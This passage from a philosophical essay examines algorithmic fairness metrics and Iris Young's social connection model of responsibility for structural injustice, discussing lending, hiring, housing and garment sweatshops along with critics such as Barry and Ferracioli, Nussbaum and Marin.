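Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, makes a similar point with a story modelled on Sandy's. Mandy is a low-paid single mother of two in a fast-growing city, where a large technology company has driven up housing costs because its well-paid employees compete for every property on the market. Mandy's landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and since other landlords are doing the same, she can't afford to rent anywhere else. She applies for a bank loan. Because of the technology company, an algorithm now allocates these loans. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans, and its ethicists recommend that the algorithm satisfy an equality-of-opportunity metric, which requires equal true-positive rates. Mandy receives the maximum amount, and a press release announces that the company has "operationalized social justice".

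Kasirzadeh expects Mandy to end up deeply in debt, and concludes that nobody can tell whether a "fair" allocation has moral force without assessing the injustices around it. In her view, the fairness metric, like most others, belongs to the distributive paradigm and leaves out the company's power in the city.

The story contains two complaints, and only the second is structural. The first is that if the loan makes Mandy worse off, the lender has chosen the wrong target. A system that predicted how borrowers would be doing five years later might have refused the loan or offered her something better. The second, which is harder for a defender of metrics to answer, is that even a loan she could easily repay would leave rents and wages as they were, and the next tenant would need one too. If every tenant got such a loan, landlords could raise the rent again. However, Mandy's city differs from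 Sandy's in having one powerful company that clearly contributes a great deal to the problem.

### Which cases are alike

Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, argue that structural injustice makes it hard to be fair, even for someone who sincerely tries, because treating like cases alike requires knowing which cases are alike. They imagine an employer who hires Emily and turns down Lakisha, names that recall a well-known experiment on racial discrimination in hiring. Emily may have been better qualified, or race may have played a part. On their account, fairness lets differences between people count to the extent that they would exist in a just society, which is hard to determine in an unjust one.

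The programming jobs raise the same difficulty. One applicant has six years of experience, interrupted by a three-year gap when she looked after her children, and another has five unbroken years. Suppose he does slightly better on a test of current skills. If mothers and fathers shared care equally, her gap might have been shorter and her score as good as his. Whoever supplies the distance *d* for individual fairness has to decide whether these two people are alike, because the formula does not determine that.

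This is a good objection to any metric that takes *d* or *Y* for granted, but it is also a problem for the structural view. Young also has to say which differences result from injustice, and she has no better access to the facts. Sometimes the cause of a difference shouldn't affect the decision. A hospital that needs a surgeon this week has to consider how well each candidate operates now, even if the weaker one had worse teachers through no fault of her own.

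Himmelreich and Lim also argue that fair procedures can preserve unjust results. A prestigious university may judge all applicants by the same standard and admit those with the highest test scores. Applicants from communities with poor schools will score badly, although they are no less able. The students who get in are then more likely to earn good salaries and send their own children to good schools, so the inequality can persist for generations even though the university treats equal scores equally. Himmelreich and Lim conclude that justice may sometimes permit treatment that is unfair in this narrow sense, such as preferential hiring, which can weaken stereotypes and provide role models.

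They are right that a fair procedure can't repair the schools, but it may still prevent a worse outcome. If the university replaced its test with alumni interviews, for example, rich applicants might gain even more.

### Why Young compares groups

So far, the structural complaint has been about groups, such as women or people from poor districts, but it isn't obvious that justice should be concerned with groups. Temkin calls inequality an "individualistic" notion in the subtitle of *Inequality*, and many philosophers likewise compare how well off different individuals are.

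Comparing social groups and comparing individuals can give opposite answers about whether inequality has grown. According to *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities*, the Black report on health in Britain found that inequality in death rates between social classes grew between 1955 and 1972. Le Grand and Rabin, who compared individual lifespans without regard to class, found that inequality fell over the same period. Both findings can be true. Suppose two manual workers die at 40 and 80, and two professionals at 42 and 82. In the next generation, the workers die at 60 and 64, and the professionals at 68 and 72. The four lifespans are now much closer together, but the gap between the class averages has risen from two years to eight.

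In *Equality of Whom?* (2001), Young defends comparing groups as a way to identify structural inequality. She defines this as the "relative constraints" that people face through the combined effect of their social positions, compared with others who have more options, and *Social Difference as a Political Resource* defines it in nearly the same words. If one programmer earns less than another, we learn little about justice, because the reason might be luck, effort or a preference for more time off. If women earn less than men in one occupation after another, and also own less and do more unpaid work, such explanations become less plausible, and we have a reason to look for a social process that causes the pattern.

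Young illustrates this with a birdcage, an image from the philosopher Marilyn Frye. Someone who examines one wire at a time can't understand why the bird doesn't fly away, since no single wire could stop it. Similarly, a programmer's career break may look like her own choice, her partner's higher wage like an accident and the company's rule like ordinary caution. It takes all three to explain why she doesn't get the job.

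Not every gap between groups has a cause of this kind, though. The variable *A* in a fairness metric can stand for any set of people who share an attribute. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, imagines a society in which people with surnames from A to M have higher incomes than the rest by coincidence. An auditor would measure this gap the same way as one between men and women, but Young would not call it structural unless some social process linked surnames to income.

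For Young, equal outcomes don't rule out injustice. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, she says that people who have overcome obstacles are not the equals of those who faced fewer, even if they now earn roughly the same. If a woman reaches a senior post after ten years of night classes and earns the same salary as a colleague whose parents paid for university, someone who compared only their present positions would find no injustice.

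### The case for judging individuals

Individualists have a practical advantage because people can check and enforce metrics. An auditor with the company's 1,000 applications could calculate the selection rates in an afternoon. The company could verify the result, and both could see next year whether the gap had closed. If managers secretly preferred men and picked 220 of them and 10 women, the true-positive rates would be 55% for men and 17% for women, and the company would have to explain the difference. Young offers no comparable test. Himmelreich and Lim, who defend her theory, admit that structural injustice is harder to grasp than harms and benefits. They say that someone who knows a structural problem exists may find it as hard to understand as to solve.

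There is also a moral objection that persons, not groups, have claims. In *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology*, Eyal (2018) contrasts philosophers, who compare individuals, with epidemiologists, who compare groups. In his 2014 draft of the paper, he argues that inequality between groups is not unfair in itself. Hay fever that affected only the residents of leafy, affluent districts would not be an injustice. Japanese-American women live longer than European-American women, but surely not by oppressing them.

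Eyal adds that group averages can mislead us about individual members. In the United States, Black children aged five to fourteen are less likely than white children to survive the next year, but the child of a Black millionaire usually has better prospects than most white children. Everyone belongs to many groups, so a person's chances "as a member of a group" depend on which group we choose. Some of the 400 men who fail the company's rule may have left work to nurse a dying parent. They have much the same complaint as the mothers, but comparing men with women hides it.

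Eyal also denies that a social cause gives people a stronger claim to help. He argues that doctors shouldn't treat a stabbing victim before someone equally badly wounded by a falling icicle. Young had appealed to Rawls, who gives priority to the basic structure of society. Eyal replies that Rawls's main reason was the structure's profound effect on people's lives, and that a genetic condition can affect a life just as profoundly.

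Finally, Young sets no threshold. Under demographic parity, the company has done enough when its selection rates are equal. Young defines structural injustice in terms of large groups and a wide range of opportunities, but doesn't say how large or how wide. With women at 35% of the company's programmers, the injustice might be over if the women who didn't apply preferred other work, but perhaps not if their teachers had discouraged them. An employer trying to comply or a court deciding a case needs a more definite standard.

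Young can answer the moral objection better than the practical ones. She agrees, as Eyal acknowledges, that groups matter only because of what happens to the people in them. His hay fever example doesn't count against her account, since no social process dominates or deprives the wealthy residents. The icicle example concerns whom to help first, while Young asks what to change so that fewer people need help. Eyal himself recommends tracking group inequality as a rough sign of other injustices.

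Lyon accepts that only individuals ultimately matter, but he gives a further reason to consider groups. When women in some countries changed the roles of the sexes at home and at work in the twentieth century, they also changed the options of girls not yet born. Nobody could have listed those girls or calculated the effect on each, so people who want to take future individuals into account must consider what will happen to women as a group. An evaluation that counts only a policy's effects on individuals alive today will miss its effects on those born later.

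The lack of a threshold is a weakness, but metrics are less precise than they seem. Demographic parity gives the company a clear target only after someone decides it is the right metric, and the COMPAS dispute shows that competent people can disagree about that. A metric based on qualifications also needs a definition of "qualified". The company could close part of its gap just by changing that definition, as it did when it stopped asking for unbroken years.

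### Changing the conditions around a decision

Several authors have tried to keep the precision of metrics while accounting for structure. Green, who draws on Young's 1990 book among other sources, calls his proposal substantive algorithmic fairness. He thinks reformers got stuck because they treated the decision as the only thing they could improve. Metrics conflict when groups differ before the decision, and the conflict matters so much because the decision has serious consequences. He therefore recommends reducing both the inequalities that feed into decisions and the harm to people who receive unfavorable ones.

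In the invented example of two groups of defendants, the false-positive rates were 20% and 5%. If a high-risk label means months in jail, that difference is serious. If it means only that the court sends a reminder before each hearing, few people will mind the same difference. Green's title promises an escape from the "impossibility of fairness", and he provides one in the sense that milder consequences make unequal error rates less harmful. The mathematical result still holds whenever base rates differ. However, his approach requires a lot from people outside the software company. Northpointe could change its formula, but it couldn't change what American courts do with a high score or why one group faces more arrests.

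### Fairness as approximate justice

Hertweck and colleagues stay closer to the existing metrics and give them a new interpretation. They begin with an ideal distribution of benefits among individuals, such as equality or enough for everyone. Real systems never achieve the ideal, so some people get less than they should. Hertweck and colleagues then check whether these shortfalls affect some groups more than others. They call an unfair distribution of deviations from the ideal "structural injustice", and they think group metrics measure it.

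This explains why someone who believes that only individuals have claims might still compare groups. Individuals' claims determine the ideal, and comparing groups helps to show whether mistakes follow a pattern. But this idea is narrower than Young's. In the hiring example, suppose the ideal is that everyone who meets the rule gets a job. The company then fails half of the qualified men (200 of 400) and half of the qualified women (30 of 60), so its mistakes are fairly distributed. If the ideal is instead that everyone who can do the work gets a job, the women excluded for career breaks count as failures too, and the result changes. The method doesn't determine which ideal to start from. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only what can be learned from a decision system's data. They agree with Kasirzadeh about the limits of metrics and warn practitioners against treating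 a satisfied metric as proof of justice.

### Models of structural change

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, build part of the structure into a mathematical model. Their main example is mortgage lending. Each applicant has a probability *π* of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone whose *π* is above a threshold. A borrower who pays on time becomes more financially secure, so *π* rises by an amount *k*. A borrower who pays late incurs penalties, and *π* falls by *ck*, where *c* measures how severe the penalties are. People who don't get a loan stay where they are. A borrower's expected change, as long as *π* stays between 0 and 1, is therefore

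*k*[*π* − *c*(1 − *π*)].

If *k* = 0.05 and *c* = 2, a borrower with a 90% chance of paying on time can expect to gain 3.5 percentage points, while one with a 60% chance can expect to lose one. If the lender refuses the second borrower, she stays at 60% while the first still gains. The gap grows whether or not she gets the loan, even though the lender has no prejudice and applies the same threshold to both. To stop it growing, the lender would have to refuse the first borrower as well, which would hold him back without helping her.

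Zhang and Hosoi prove a general version of this for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Under certain conditions, a common threshold can narrow the gap between the groups only by harming the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. They then examine what they call structural interventions, which change the consequences of paying late. If *c* falls from 2 to 1, the weaker borrower can expect to gain one point instead of losing one, and the stronger borrower can expect to gain four. The gap still grows, but by three points instead of four and a half. They also find that a policymaker who cares more about total gains than about equality should sometimes help only the disadvantaged group.

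The results depend on how a loan's effects are modeled. Zhang and Hosoi report that Liu and colleagues found that fairness constraints can sometimes make borrowers' scores fall further, while Williams and Kolter, using a slightly different rule for updating scores, found that they can sometimes bring groups together. The structure in Zhang and Hosoi's model is also much simpler than Young's, consisting largely of a few fixed numbers, one of which a policymaker can reduce, whereas Young's structures include the habits and expectations of millions of people. But the model gives a precise example of her claim that unprejudiced people following a uniform rule can keep an inequality going.

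### Measuring social determinants

Tang, London and colleagues, including Kasirzadeh, proposed in 2025 that researchers change what they measure. Their conference paper, *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2026), argues that the field concentrates too much on traits such as race and sex. Two Black women may live under very different conditions, while neighbours of different races may have the same polluted air and underfunded school. Researchers often can't see this because standard data sets, including the widely used Adult data set, leave out addresses.

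Tang and colleagues define a social determinant as a variable that meets three conditions. First, it describes a context, such as a neighbourhood or an institution, so it has the same value for everyone there. Second, social forces, such as public investment, largely explain why it varies between contexts. Third, if researchers calculate it by combining data about individuals, they must not have drawn the context's boundaries according to those individuals' characteristics. An applicant's race fails the first condition. A zip code fails the second because it is only a postal label. School funding per pupil within the zip code passes all three, and Tang and colleagues observe that schools, unlike zip codes, can be improved.

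Tang and colleagues support the proposal with a model of college admissions, American census data and a study of breast cancer screening in a health system. The admissions model has a rich region and a poor region, with minority applicants relatively concentrated in the poor one. It assumes that applicants' academic preparation depends on their region and, within each region, does not depend on their race. Under these assumptions, they show that a policy aimed only at race can create new structural injustice. This might happen if a college reserves places for minority students and fills many of them from the rich region. Applicants from the poor region, whatever their race, may then find it harder to get in, even though they had worse schools.

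This method addresses Eyal's complaint about the millionaire's child because it classifies people by their living conditions as well as their group. It could also help with the hiring example, where a researcher might measure the supply of childcare near each applicant's home or how many local employers insist on unbroken careers. Someone still has to judge how large a difference in school funding must be to count as unjust. A college that finds such a difference among its applicants can consider it in admissions, but it doesn't set their schools' budgets.

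## Responsibility without blame

Many people affect how much money a school gets. Officials propose the budget, residents vote on the taxes that pay for it, and families who can afford to move leave for districts with better schools. Few of them do anything that others would call wrong, so it is unclear what any of them owes a pupil in a poor district. Young's answer is a kind of responsibility that does not depend on blame, which she explains by contrasting it with a more familiar kind.

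### The liability model

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility, which comes from law and everyday morality, the liability model. We begin with a harm and look back for the agent whose action caused it, so that we can blame or punish that agent or demand compensation. The agent, which can be an organisation if it acts as a single unit, must have acted voluntarily and known enough about what it was doing. A driver who injures a cyclist while reading a message meets these conditions, but one who causes the same injury during an unforeseeable heart attack has an excuse.

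Strict liability removes that excuse by making people answer for certain harms even if they did not intend them and could not have prevented them. An owner may have to pay when her property accidentally damages a neighbour's, and an employer may have to pay for what an employee did. Young counts strict liability as part of the liability model, although it sounds close to responsibility without blame. A court that applies it still looks back at a finished event and picks out one party to pay, which usually means that others do not have to.

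Young calls the liability model indispensable and does not want to replace it. A society that respects people as individuals has to hold them to account for how they treat one another, and it needs clear rules of evidence before it does so. In the clothing trade, she wants courts to punish factory owners who break labour law, and she sees no excuse for American authorities that fail to enforce it.

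Young's doubts about blame concern the people and firms further from the factory. Drawing on the economists Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman, she describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney buys clothes from the Philippines through an American importer, which passes the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hires a contractor, the contractor hires smaller factories, and some of the sewing goes to people who work at home. A factory owner who pays too little can say, often truthfully, that a competitor would take the order if he raised his prices. The government can say that investors will leave if it raises standards, and the retailer can say that it neither owns the factory nor employs the workers. Some of these excuses are weak, but a court that looks for culprits will mostly find small, replaceable ones. Young writes that when one factory shuts, two more are likely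 to open elsewhere.

Current law and custom don't require a landlord like Sandy's to find his tenants somewhere to live before he sells to a developer. Young points out that requiring this would itself be a structural change, because it would give owners more influence over who lives where.

### Five features of political responsibility

Young's alternative is the social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. She calls this political responsibility, and in the 2003 lecture she distinguishes it from liability in five ways.

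In Young's account, people can be responsible for a structural injustice even when others are guilty of crimes within it. This differs from a criminal case, where the other suspects usually go free once a jury convicts someone. If a factory manager hires thugs to beat workers who organise, he and the thugs are guilty of a crime, but the retailer and its customers are still responsible for the system in which such factories thrive.

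Young also questions the assumptions behind liability. Blame presupposes that someone has disturbed an acceptable state of affairs, which compensation is meant to restore. Structural injustice is part of the normal state of affairs, so there is no acceptable state to restore. In the clothing trade, the normal conditions Young wants people to question include fashion seasons, advertising budgets larger than the sums spent on workers, and unemployment so high that workers are afraid to complain.

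Political responsibility is mainly forward-looking because structural injustice, unlike a robbery, is ongoing. People still need to study the past, but to learn how the structure came about rather than whom to punish.

People also have discretion over how to meet their responsibility for structural injustice. Young follows the philosopher Robert Goodin in contrasting duties, which tell people what to do, with responsibilities, which tell them what to bring about. Someone who files her tax return on time has done her duty, but a parent responsible for a child's health can follow every rule and still fall short if the child stays ill for lack of an obvious remedy. People can therefore choose the means but not the aim. Erck develops this side of the theory in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, asking what the goal of remedying injustice requires of people beyond simply doing something.

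Finally, people share the responsibility and meet it by acting together. Young borrows the philosopher Larry May's distinction between collective and shared responsibility. A company can be collectively responsible for an oil spill even if no particular employee is responsible, whereas when people share a responsibility, each person bears part of it. No single shopper can improve a factory by refusing to buy its shirts, so each has to persuade and organise others.

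Young later changed this list. Her 2006 article drops discretion and makes collective action a separate feature, whereas the lecture had mentioned collective action only in explaining how people share responsibility. The 2011 book keeps the later list, though Risse reports that it still uses discretion to answer the worry that individuals will have too much to do. Young's claim about collective action also became stronger. In 2003 she says that people can "best" discharge their responsibility through collective action, and by 2005 that they can do so "only" in this way. The earlier wording is easier to defend, because a journalist who exposes a factory on her own has surely done part of what she owes, even if nothing changes until others take up the story.

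### Young's debt to Arendt

Young took the distinction between guilt and responsibility from Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist who considered it in relation to the Nazi period. Arendt disliked hearing Germans say after the war that they were all guilty. If everyone is guilty, she argued, nobody is, and those who committed the crimes can hide among those who did not. In her view, individuals are guilty for what they themselves did, while members of a community bear political responsibility for what it does in their name. Gordon, in *Comments on Iris M. Young*, sees another German influence, and describes Young's 2004 article as in effect applying Karl Jaspers's book *The Question of German Guilt* to America and the rest of the rich world.

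Young agrees with Arendt that guilt is individual, and she adopts Arendt's wide sense of "political", which covers people acting together in public as well as what governments do. But she disagrees with Arendt about the source of responsibility. As Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli note in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young does not base it on membership of a political community. On her account, a foreigner who buys a condominium in Sandy's city shares responsibility for its housing problem even if he cannot yet vote there.

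Young's version suits a world economy better than Arendt's, but it cannot explain inherited responsibility as Arendt's can. A German born in 1950 contributed nothing to the crimes of the Nazi state. Arendt can say that he inherits responsibility for them as a citizen, while Young has to find a present injustice that those crimes left behind and to which he contributes.

### Working out what to do

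People who share a responsibility need not have equal shares. In 2003 Young suggested that they consider four "parameters": connection, power, privilege and interest.

Connection is the link between a person's actions and the injustice. Home buyers who learn that their choices help to price out poorer tenants have to at least discuss the problem with others and consider what they could do together. Power is the capacity to influence the process, and people who cannot respond to every injustice should concentrate on those they can influence most. Privilege means benefiting from the structure. A well-paid tenant has little power over the housing market, but she could adapt to a fairer one without serious hardship, so Young expects more of her than of Sandy. Interest is what a person stands to gain or lose from change. The powerful often gain most from keeping things as they are, so people with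 less power have to put pressure on them.

In later versions of her account, Young replaces connection with "collective ability", the capacity to use organisations that already exist. Marin recounts Young's main example, the American students who campaigned against sweatshops from the late 1990s. A university buys and licenses far more clothing than any one student does, and it already has societies, meetings and newspapers that students can use to reach one another. The campaigners used these to persuade universities to support groups that monitor factories.

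*I. Young's Social Connection Model* draws a distinction that explains the change. Young's theory uses one principle to identify who is responsible for an injustice and another to guide those people in deciding what to do. Connection is part of the first principle. Everyone who is responsible on Young's account is connected to the injustice, so connection alone does little to help divide the work among them.

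### Why victims share the responsibility

Sandy rents, commutes and shops in the same city as everyone else, so she contributes to the process that harms her. Young accepts that Sandy therefore shares responsibility for changing it. Under the liability model this conclusion would be objectionable, because blaming victims usually excuses other people. But Sandy's share of political responsibility does not cancel anyone else's.

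Young also gives practical reasons for victims to share responsibility. They have the strongest interest in change and often know best how the injustice works. She cites research showing that employer-funded factory inspection schemes that don't meaningfully involve workers are often ineffective, and that some leave workers worse off. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Council, an audience member worried that activists turn distant workers into exotic victims. Young replied that paternalistic aid treats people only as victims, and that her model gives them the same agency as anyone else.

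Asking more of people who already have the least is still troubling. A garment worker who tries to form a union may lose her job, and Young reports that some have been beaten or killed. Her parameters partly address this. Victims' interest in change is a reason for them to lead and for others to listen to them, but better-off people's privilege is a reason for them to bear most of the burden. Young says that where workers cannot organise freely, they can meet their responsibility only if others publicise their complaints, send money and put pressure on those who block the union. This seems right, although "responsibility" is then a strong word for what the workers have, since it would be odd to criticise a machinist for staying silent when speaking might get her killed.

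### Whether liability lets people off

Young's case for the social connection model depends on four claims:

1. If we use only the liability model, most people who take part in a structural injustice have no responsibility for it.
2. In fact they do have a responsibility, because they contribute to the injustice.
3. They do not deserve blame for it.
4. They can meet the responsibility by persuading others and acting with them.

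Barry and Ferracioli reject the claim about the liability model, arguing that holding one agent liable doesn't logically clear anyone else. If a factory owner keeps dangerous machines because a retailer demands ever lower prices, an injured worker can have a claim against both. They also think Young's idea of causation is too narrow. In her 2011 book she says that a person is liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without that person's action. But suppose Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join. The house would have burned without Alice's fire and also without Helen's, yet courts would hold both women liable.

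Legal theorists test for contribution in such cases by checking whether an action was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. For example, a council of seven needs four votes to reject a plan for cheap apartments, and all seven members vote against it. No single vote makes a difference, since the plan would fail without it. But any four of the votes are enough to reject the plan, and each vote is necessary to the groups of four that include it, so all seven members contribute. Barry and Ferracioli suggest that we could hold people liable in a similar way for unjust economic rules if they help to sustain the rules, can find out about better ones and can act without great sacrifice.

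This is a strong objection to what Young says about causation. It is weaker against her view of how people use liability in practice, because in the lecture she says only that it "usually" functions to absolve others. Barry and Ferracioli also have some evidence about practice. When campaigners blamed Nike for conditions in its suppliers' factories, shoppers did not conclude that the problem had nothing to do with them, and many joined in. However, the campaigners mostly accused the company, not its customers. Their success shows that blaming a powerful firm can mobilise other people, which is compatible with Young's warning that people who feel accused themselves tend to make excuses or look for someone else to blame.

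Other critics also doubt that Young has found two separate models. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, agrees that structural injustice calls for a new conception of responsibility but rejects several assumptions behind her distinction. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* welcomes the way her model directs Americans towards dismantling the military system behind unjust wars. But it denies that the model describes a new type of responsibility, and objects that the model plays down voters' culpability for re-electing George W. Bush during the Iraq war.

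The best defense of Young is that her critics have kept the word "liability" but changed what it involves. Barry and Ferracioli's version applies to millions of people who broke no rule, and it requires them to work for reform or pay so that others can. That is close to what Young asks for, so the two sides disagree mainly about people who have already failed to act.

### Responsible for everything

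In the 2003 lecture, Young considers the objection that if contributing to an injustice is enough to make people responsible, almost everyone is responsible for almost everything. Part of her answer is that people have this responsibility only for injustices in which they take part. Others may still have some reason to help. In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, for example, Gädeke (2021) argues that bystanders who play no part in domination have a limited responsibility to support the struggle against it. Young adds that serious, widespread and long-lasting violations of basic rights should come before lesser injustices, and that the parameters help people decide where to put their effort.

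In a world economy, people take part in so many unjust processes that limiting their responsibility to those processes excludes very little. A nurse might rent out a small apartment, buy cheap clothes and sit on a school board. Her vote on the board gives her power, which is a reason to work on the schools. The housing shortage raises her income, and that privilege is a reason to work on housing. If the worst violations of rights are in the clothing factories, their severity is a reason to work on those. Young offers no formula for ranking these considerations and leaves the nurse to use her judgment.

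This discretion protects the nurse from impossible demands, but she could also go to one meeting a year and say that she has used it. Young responds that others may criticise people who do too little, but she does not say how much is enough or exactly what counts as contributing to an injustice. Barry and Ferracioli reasonably ask for more precision, because it is unclear whether the nurse contributes to sweatshops if she buys her clothes second-hand, or if her pension fund owns shares in a retailer.

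The best defence of Young here is to compare her position with the two views of global justice she rejects. Hers is vaguer than either but easier to believe. One of the rejected views would require the nurse to relieve suffering everywhere until she began to suffer herself, and the other would give the women who sewed her clothes no claim of justice on her.

### People who fail to act

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote the foreword to Young's 2011 book and used it to disagree with her about blame. Nussbaum argues that a person who has a responsibility to tackle some social ill and fails to take it up is guilty of that failure once the time to act has passed. She thinks this follows simply from what "ought" means.

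Barry and Ferracioli imagine that shoppers and executives do nothing for twenty years while millions of workers suffer. If Young excuses this inaction, people have little reason to act now instead of later. Her model would also reward waste, because a country that spent its money on weapons would have less capacity to help than a thriftier one and would therefore owe less. If Young does hold people to account for the twenty years, her model becomes much more like liability. Gentile reports that Goodin and Barry (2021), in *Responsibility for structural injustice*, again ask why anyone should act on a responsibility if failure carries no guilt.

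Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, defends Young against the charge of inconsistency by comparing her idea of responsibility to the word "tomorrow". "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, without contradiction. Similarly, Young can say that a person has a responsibility at each moment to act from then on, without saying that it turns into guilt afterwards. The comparison shows that such a concept is possible, but not that we should use it. A friend who promises to help someone move house and doesn't come can be blamed, even though the promise was about the future.

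Smyth thinks that people could not live by Young's concept. He imagines telling some kind-hearted homeowners about Sandy while assuring them that nobody blames them. He argues that if they feel enough compassion to want to help and then do nothing, they will feel guilty, because both feelings come from caring about what happens to her. He cites a study that linked guilt to burnout among highly empathetic nurses. This evidence is only suggestive, because nurses see their patients every day and most homeowners never meet Sandy. Smyth's better point is that Young's theory also seems to leave no room for praise. If the homeowners organise and get cheap apartments built, it would be strange to tell them they have nothing to be proud of. He would prefer to appeal to integrity, the refusal to be part of an unjust system even when one's own part makes no difference.

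A passage from Young that Smyth quotes leaves room for a compromise. She says that people should not be blamed for the injustice they contribute to, or for trying to correct it and failing, but that others "can and should" criticise those who take no action. Smyth doubts that people can tell such criticism from blame. If he is right, Young would do better to accept Nussbaum's point and limit her rejection of blame to what people contribute in the ordinary course of life. A homeowner might then be at fault for ignoring the housing shortage for twenty years, but not for having caused it. This would be a small concession, and Young's list of features would still explain why such fault is often hard to establish. People have discretion over which injustices they address, so someone who did nothing about housing may have spent those years working on schools. Someone who did nothing about any injustice,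 although it would have been easy, could not offer that defence.

Matheson Russell, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, proposed a larger revision in a conference talk in July 2026. Russell (2026) would replace Young's contrast between looking forward and looking back with "duties of superintendence", which are duties to monitor how social systems work, evaluate them by standards of justice and manage them accordingly. Citizens and institutions both have these duties, especially states and other powerful bodies whose job is to regulate social life. People can have a justified grievance against those who neglect these duties, even if nobody is culpable for directly causing the harm.

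Russell's proposal answers Nussbaum's objection because people can neglect oversight over a period. A building inspector who never visits a site, for example, is to blame for the missed visits even if the builder caused the building to collapse. The proposal fits a housing department well. It fits tenants and shoppers less easily, since they have neither the information nor the authority to supervise a market, so Russell discusses when people have an excuse. It is also harder to apply to clothing supply chains that cross several borders, because no single institution oversees the whole chain.

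### People who would rather not know

Young expects people to accept their responsibility once they understand it. In *Responsibility and ignorance*, Hayward (2017) doubts that they will in the case of racial injustice. Hayward draws on the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that white people's ignorance about race protects their advantages and is more than a gap in their education. If privileged people have a motive not to know, explaining their responsibilities to them will change little. Hayward concludes that change requires disruptive politics, in which people withdraw the cooperation that others rely on, as in a strike. Disruption makes the injustice hard to ignore and creates an opening for new laws and institutions.

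A chapter of Young's 2011 book describes how people avoid responsibility. They treat the market as a force of nature, deny any connection with the harm, say that those close to them come first, or insist that the problem is someone else's job. According to Risse, Young's chapter on global justice ends by calling for "vocal criticism, organized contestation, a measure of indignation, and concerted public pressure". Her model also has a place for strikes, because they are collective action.

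Hayward is nevertheless right about a weakness in Young's strategy. Young avoids blame partly because it makes people defensive, but people who have a motive not to listen will probably become defensive anyway. A rent strike will annoy landlords even if the tenants explain that they are not blaming anyone. Young could reply that disruption gets attention but does not settle what should replace the old arrangement, and that a new arrangement will last only if opponents eventually cooperate. Her blame-free language may then be more useful in the negotiations after a strike than before it.

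### Power from within a structure

Marin argues in the *American Political Science Review* that Young misunderstands where the power to change a structure comes from. Young connects people to injustice through their social positions, as tenants, buyers or employers. But when she discusses how they should respond, she describes citizens who leave those positions behind and persuade one another in public. Marin thinks this overlooks their main source of power. A position gives people access to particular resources and to shared understandings of what those resources mean. By using these in unexpected ways, people can disrupt the structure that depends on their position.

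Marin's main example is the campaign for wages for housework, which began in the 1970s. The campaigners argued that capitalism depends on unpaid work at home to feed, comfort and raise its workers, and that it hides this by treating the work as an expression of love. They addressed women as the people who did that work. By demanding a wage, women applied an idea from factory work to housework and showed that it too was work, which they could therefore refuse to do. Marin argues that the demand could be disruptive even if nobody ever paid the wage, but she does not claim that it was the best political strategy.

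The student campaign against sweatshops also supports Marin's argument. Young attributes its success to the students' ability to communicate and organise, but Marin points out that the public also listened because people regarded college students as respectable and well informed. The same leaflets might have had less effect if unemployed teenagers had handed them out.

Young has a better reply than Marin acknowledges. In the 2003 lecture she says that people's positions give them different opportunities to influence outcomes, and that a position may require "something different from or additional to the tasks normally assigned" to it. A mortgage officer who uses her knowledge of the bank's rules to show how they exclude single parents would fit both theories. But Marin is right that Young says much more about joining campaigns than about what people can do in the positions they already hold.

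Marin's approach also needs persuasion. She acknowledges that a woman who stops behaving as others expect of women is likely to face sanctions, and that the position itself comes into doubt only when many women do the same, so somebody has to convince them to act together. The risks differ greatly between positions. A professor who refuses to follow a custom may have an awkward meeting with the dean, but a machinist who refuses to work through the night may lose her job, and the factory can replace her the next morning.

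## When powerful firms could prevent the injustice

Young holds that a sewing machinist and the brand that ordered the clothes share responsibility for changing the clothing trade, and that neither is to blame for the structure they work in. The brand has a great deal of influence over the trade, while a machinist who can lose her job overnight has little. Several of Young's readers think her view is too lenient on the brand.

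### The garment sweatshop

In *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, Young (2004) set out to explain the claim, which many people found absurd, that shoppers and students in Chicago have a responsibility towards workers in Manila. The workers she describes are mostly women, many of them young. In her 2005 article, Young adds that some are 13 or 14, and that the workers typically work ten to sixteen hours a day in busy seasons and often earn far less than the legal minimum wage. J.C. Penney, whose Philippine supply chain she traces, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

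The workers' wages often make up less than 6% of the price in the shop, or under $1.20 of a $20 shirt. If the brand arranged for their wages to double, and every firm in the chain passed on only the extra cost, the shirt would still cost less than $21.20. A brand could probably manage that, but a factory that doubled wages on its own would lose the order to a competitor.

Young asks different things of the people along this chain. She blames factory owners, managers and the local governments that permit sweatshops, but she makes some allowance for poor countries that compete for investment by setting up export processing zones, where factories are exempt from taxes and rules that apply elsewhere. She expects the senior decision-makers of large retailers such as Gap to take responsibility for working conditions because of their companies' size and reach.

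Shoppers have little power individually, so Young wants them to pressure retailers together, for example through an organised boycott. McKeown (2022), in *Responsibility*, gives more weight to individual purchases, and notes that a middle-class shopper can buy ethically made clothes more easily than a working-class one.

The retailer fits this scheme badly. Young accepts that many subcontractors operate on the edge of solvency, but she reports that the big brands usually make handsome profits, so the brands can't offer the same excuse. She still writes that executives who think the campaigners are blaming them "rightly become indignant". Elsewhere she points out that people inside such a company may all be doing their jobs well. The spokeswoman issues statements of concern, the lawyer checks that the contracts are legal, and the sales clerk flatters customers. Replacing them would change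 nothing, because the problem is how the company defines their tasks. This argument is a good defence of the clerk, but not of the executives who define the tasks.

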